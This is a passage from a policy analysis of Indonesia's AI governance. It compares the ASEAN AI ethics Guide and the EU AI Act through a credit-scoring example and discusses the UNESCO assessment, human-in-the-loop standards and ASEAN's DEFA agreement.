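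The assessment's findings may have influenced the drafts. OECD (2026) lists gaps in ethical readiness, infrastructure and data among the challenges behind the roadmap, and UNESCO's method covers all three. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, since almost anyone studying Indonesia would name the same gaps. According to TV BRICS, Nezar also said in Bangkok that completing the assessment was one of the steps Indonesia had taken to turn UNESCO's principles into policy. An assessment can help a government decide what to do, but patients and bank customers are not protected until someone acts on it.

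UNESCO's most specific proposal was a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence, which would coordinate policy across ministries, set standards, guide investment and regulation, and bring in companies, universities and civil society. No such agency appears to exist. Komdigi is still in charge of both drafts, and it wrote the roadmap with temporary working groups. In July 2025, The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025) described AI innovation as still fragmented across government, universities and business, which is the problem the agency was meant to solve.

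Komdigi may not want a new body that would take over some of its work. There is also a reasonable argument against creating one, since Indonesia is short of AI specialists, and those it has might do more good inside the health and banking regulators than in another office in Jakarta. But someone would still have to settle disagreements between ministries, and working groups are badly suited to that once the drafting is over.

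On capacity, UNESCO asked for fair access to AI education, resources and infrastructure, particularly for researchers and start-ups outside the capital. The government has since started an AI Talent Factory to train young developers, according to UGM's *Indonesia Launches AI Talent Factory Workshop to Build the Next Generation of*. UGM is a university in Yogyakarta, so some of the effort has reached beyond Jakarta. The roadmap's target of 100,000 people with AI skills a year would produce half a million in five years, only about one-eighteenth of the 9 million workers the country lacks, though most of those 9 million would be other kinds of technology workers. Poor connections also still hold back AI development in some areas, according to the report that The Jakarta Post quoted in July 2025.

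RRI's *Indonesia Advances Ethical AI Readiness with UNESCO Framework* (2026), a news item from May, relies on webinar remarks by IGAK Satrya Wibawa, Indonesia's deputy permanent delegate to UNESCO, about the purpose of the assessment. He was almost certainly talking about the 2024 exercise, since the item mentions no new launch, team or consultation. However, its statement that Indonesia's role in UNESCO "now includes the adoption" of the method could give the impression that the country had only just begun the assessment or had started a second one.

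A second assessment would be worthwhile. UNESCO designed the process for countries to repeat, so they can check their progress against the roadmap. Some of Indonesia's answers from 2024 are probably out of date, because it held its consultations before AI agents became a concern. Komdigi is now drafting rules on agents.

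## Choosing among foreign models: the ASEAN Guide and the EU AI Act

When Komdigi writes rules on agents or anything else, it can borrow from governments that started earlier. Nezar thinks Indonesia should study foreign models, take what suits it and develop shared standards with its neighbours.

Borrowing from the EU AI Act could save a lot of work, since European officials have already spent years arguing over definitions. But copying the whole law is risky in a country with too few people to enforce it.

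### What Nezar would borrow

At a public relations conference in Bali in late 2024, Nezar said Indonesia was looking at all the regulations emerging abroad to find what best fitted its context, ANTARA reported. He described American and Chinese regulation as vertical, meaning that each rule covers one sector or technology, and European regulation as horizontal, meaning that the same rules cover every sector. As evidence for the American case, ANTARA's account noted that states have different AI laws. Those differences result from federalism and don't show that regulation is vertical, since a single state can pass a law that covers every sector.

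He went into more detail in early 2025, at the launch of a centre against cybercrime. According to ANTARA (2025), he said that American rules promote innovation through free competition, that China does something similar with more state control, and that the European Union settles the important values first and then makes policies for each sector. He suggested that countries at an early stage combine the horizontal and vertical approaches. For example, a general law could require everyone to assess the risks of their AI systems, and the banking regulator could add detailed rules on loans.

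In April 2025 he called the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act "among the best frameworks" but said Indonesia would have to adjust them, ANTARA (2025) reported. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal content and other harms on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act with the market power of the largest platforms, so neither is an AI law.

He did praise the AI Act two months later in Bangkok, when he met Huub Janssen of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. According to VOI's *Komdigi Learns The EU AI Act Model*, he said Indonesia had learned from the Act's "balance between innovation and protection". Janssen advised that regulators cannot fully control how AI works technically but can regulate its effects, and that they need enough power to make large technology companies comply.

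VOI reported that by 2026 Nezar was describing Indonesia's own approach as horizontal, with principles and norms first and the sectors afterwards. He had described the European approach in almost the same way a year earlier. The similarity doesn't make Indonesia's rules European, because "horizontal" refers to how many sectors a rule covers rather than how strict it is, and even a voluntary code can be horizontal.

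In these statements, Nezar favours selective borrowing, with considerable sympathy for Europe. He does not appear to have argued publicly against copying the AI Act, or to have commented on the ASEAN Guide by name. The main weakness of his position is that he hasn't explained which parts of the Act would suit Indonesia, so "whatever fits" could mean strict duties for banks or almost none.

His emphasis also changes with the audience. At a 2025 workshop run by the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies, he stressed that ethical norms can adapt to innovation as long as they remain consistent with global principles, according to ANTARA (2025). This is compatible with what he told Janssen, but he has not said whether innovation or protection should take priority when they conflict.

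### What is in the ASEAN Guide

The ASEAN Guide is mainly for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI commercially, but it also includes recommendations for governments. Companies that choose to follow it must still obey national law. The Guide draws on UNESCO's Recommendation, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and Singapore's framework for companies, so a government that used only the Guide would still be borrowing from Europe.

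The seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Few companies would object to any of these. The advice on how to run AI projects inside a company is more useful, and it has four parts:

- **Internal governance:** The company decides who is responsible for its AI. It might set up an ethics board and send the riskiest projects there, although ASEAN accepts that small firms may lack the staff.
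- **Human involvement:** The company decides how much control people should keep over the system's decisions.
- **Operations management:** Staff check the data, test the system and keep monitoring it after launch.
- **Communication:** The company tells people when it is using AI and helps employees whose jobs change.

To decide on human involvement, the company estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on questions such as whether the system affects people's livelihoods or privacy and whether anyone can undo the damage. The company then chooses among three levels:

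| Level | Who makes the decision | ASEAN's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person decides, using the AI system's recommendation | A doctor diagnosing a patient |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI system decides, but a person monitors it and can step in | A driver supervising a car in self-driving mode |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI system decides, and nobody can override it | Software recommending products to shoppers |

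A system can run with little human control if harm is unlikely and would be minor. If harm is likely and would be severe, the ASEAN Guide recommends a human in the loop. The advice is less clear for a system that rarely fails but causes severe harm when it does. In one passage the Guide treats high severity alone as enough for tight human control, but its recommendation for a human in the loop mentions both severity and likelihood.

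At the regional level, ASEAN also recommended setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the Guide for generative AI and collecting practical examples from companies. The working group now exists, and IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. None of the recommendations involves inspecting or penalising companies.

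In the adaptation for generative AI, ASEAN (2025) makes nine policy recommendations, on subjects such as security, AI for the public good, research on safety and alignment, and content provenance (records of where a text or image came from). According to *Singapore*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, they are generally similar to those in Singapore's own framework. The six main risks in the adaptation include deepfakes, factual errors and embedded bias, and Juwita reports that it also discusses longer-term risks from the most advanced models.

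### A credit score under the Guide

Suppose an Indonesian bank uses software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The ASEAN Guide lists assessing creditworthiness among the uses where a badly managed system could repeat existing discrimination.

The bank would first state its purpose, perhaps faster and more consistent decisions, and then assess the possible harm. A wrong refusal could stop a family buying a home or a shopkeeper buying stock, and a biased system would repeat the mistake with thousands of applicants. The bank should therefore treat the system as high-risk and put a human in the loop, so that the software recommends a decision and a loan officer makes it. The officer would need to understand the main factors behind each recommendation, because ASEAN warns of "rubber stamping", where people get so used to approving a system's output that they miss its errors.

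The bank would also check its data. Farmers and market traders who deal mostly in cash might hardly appear if it trained the software on records of past borrowers. Leaving out ethnicity would not necessarily prevent discrimination, since an applicant's district might be a good predictor of ethnicity. ASEAN recommends keeping characteristics such as ethnicity out of the decision but using them to test whether the system treats groups differently. The bank should tell applicants that it uses AI, explain the main reasons for a decision and keep checking the results as its customers change.

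This is good advice, but the bank rates the risk of its own system. A company that makes tiny loans through an app could decide that refusing someone $20 does little harm, call the system medium-risk, and let the software make the decisions while a supervisor only monitors it. Under the Guide, no regulator checks that judgement, and a rejected applicant has nobody to complain to unless national law provides someone.

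### The same score under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by how people use them, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses are legal but carry extensive duties. The third tier includes uses such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Uses in the fourth tier carry few or no duties.

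Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a lender cannot decide for itself that its scoring system is medium-risk. Software that only detects fraud is not on the list, according to the vendor Meelo.

Most of the Act's duties resemble ASEAN's advice. The software company and the bank have to manage risks, check the data, keep the system accurate and be able to show that they have done so. According to *The EU AI Act Is Here*, a guide from another vendor, Rotascale, somebody must be able to understand the system's output and override it, and the bank must be able to explain the output to the people affected. The big difference is that only the Act penalises companies that ignore it. Meelo notes that they risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

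These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028.
- High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

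Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a lender's software is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the supplier can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and, since August, the duty to label deepfakes from new systems.

At the start of December 2026, then, a European who is refused a bank loan gets no more help from the Act's high-risk rules than an Indonesian does from the Guide, but European lenders, unlike Indonesian ones, know a deadline is coming.

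Some Indonesian companies also have to prepare for that date. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A Jakarta company that sells scoring software to a German bank would have to comply, but a Jakarta bank that scores customers in Surabaya would not.

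### Keeping a human in the loop

In March 2026 Nezar seemed to ask for more human control over AI than ASEAN recommends. At an Asia-Europe Meeting human rights seminar in Yogyakarta, Indonesia promoted "human-in-the-loop" AI as a global standard, according to RRI's *Indonesia Champions Human-Centric AI Governance at International ASEM Forum* (2026). Nezar said the aim was "system designs that ensure humans remain in the lead".

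Taken literally, this standard would go much further than the Guide. The Guide considers a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, and it accepts that some harmless systems need no human control. If the standard covered every AI decision, an online shop would need staff to approve each product recommendation.

Nezar probably meant something narrower. RRI emphasises strategic sectors such as public services and security, and says automated systems stay under human "supervision", which in ASEAN's terms is closer to human-over-the-loop. None of his direct quotations contains the phrase "human-in-the-loop". A standard that required human control only of high-risk systems would be close to both the Guide and the AI Act.

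Agents make the question harder because one working for a bank might take hundreds of small steps before it moves any money. A person who had to approve every step would soon stop reading them, but approving only the final payment might let an earlier mistake through. One solution is to require approval for steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large transfer. Nezar does not seem to have explained which steps he would require a person to approve, and a global standard would have to specify them.

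### Voluntary rules or binding ones

ASEAN's members are at very different stages with AI. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts Singapore, which has its own toolkit for testing AI, with Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which are in the early stages of using AI. Voluntary rules let all of them take part while the poorer members build their skills. A binding regional law would need every member's agreement, so it would probably either take many years or require very little.

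The EU's delay supports this argument. It happened mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. If the EU could not prepare everything on time, Laos would certainly struggle to do so.

The Lowy article also gives two arguments against this approach, that ASEAN has little power to enforce anything and that its members may drift towards European, American or Chinese rules until a company faces a different set in each country. It recommends a regional review of how members apply the principles, national AI offices, and money and technical help for the countries that are behind. A review would be an easy first step because governments could see which members were doing nothing without having to agree on penalties.

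Another argument for binding rules is that exporters have to meet EU law anyway, so similar rules at home would cost them little. This applies only to companies with European customers. About 97 per cent of ASEAN's businesses are micro, small or medium-sized, and most of them presumably sell close to home. For a lender in Surabaya, complying with an Indonesian law modelled on the AI Act would be a new expense. Protecting the lender's customers would be a better reason to impose it.

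Unequal capacity is a good reason not to write one binding law for all of ASEAN, but a much weaker reason for Indonesia to have no binding rules of its own, especially in banking, where its regulator already inspects companies. Indonesia could adopt the most important part of the European model, a legal list of high-risk uses, and leave out much of the paperwork. The list would include credit scoring, lenders would have to explain why they refused a loan, and the financial regulator would handle complaints. This would fit Nezar's mix of horizontal and vertical rules very well, although he has not proposed it in these terms.

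### Nezar's work through ASEAN

Nezar's most concrete work with ASEAN has been on training. In June 2026 he spoke at the signing of an agreement with the ASEAN Foundation to expand AI Ready ASEAN, a programme that runs through 2028. ANTARA (2026) reported a target of 250,000 more trainees. He said he saw ASEAN as a "technological unity" whose members could share experience and technology.

According to the foundation's director, the programme had given AI skills to 5.3 million people in two years. Some of them have probably learned much less than others, since the methods range from workshops to online modules and awareness campaigns. The training is still useful for the Guide's purposes, because a loan officer who understands AI is less likely to approve a bad recommendation without questioning it, but it would not produce many people who can audit a scoring system.

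Nezar's minister, Meutya Hafid, made the broader political proposal in June 2026, when she called for a common ASEAN framework on AI governance (The Star, *Indonesia presses for common Asean AI governance framework*, 2026). ANTARA (2026) lists her three principles as "sovereign, interoperable, and trusted". Nezar has spoken, in Bangkok and elsewhere, of harmonised and shared standards.

Sovereignty and interoperability can conflict. Meutya wants national control over data, computing capacity and AI models, but also recognition across borders. If Indonesia required all loan data to stay in the country, a scoring company in Singapore could meet every Indonesian fairness standard and still be unable to offer its service. Governments can reduce the conflict by keeping only the most sensitive data within their borders, but they would first have to agree on what counts as sensitive.

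ASEAN has also started to cooperate on safety. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, its members issued a declaration establishing an AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). This too is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*.

### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN now has a binding agreement that mentions AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which its members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of talks. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first stand-alone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. Singapore's trade ministry said it would enter into force 180 days after the signing, which would be mid-May 2027.

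It is unclear how much the agreement requires on AI. When negotiators finished in May, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI only once in its statement, as an example of "emerging technologies" in a long list of topics. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as possible first projects. The text was still unpublished on 15 November, according to the Taiwanese report *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026). Even a binding agreement could commit members only to "cooperate" on AI, which would not help a rejected loan applicant.

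DEFA's rules on data may affect AI more than its clause on AI does. Clearer rules for sending data abroad would make it easier for a company in one member state to score borrowers in another. Meutya praised DEFA and asked for national control over data in the same speech, so Indonesia will have to decide how much of its data to let leave the country.

DEFA also lets some countries start a project when they are ready and others join later. Gan said this would stop ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. The same method could work for AI rules. Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia, for example, could agree on common tests for credit-scoring systems without waiting for all eleven members. But Indonesia would first need its own credit-scoring rules, or it would have little to contribute to the talks.
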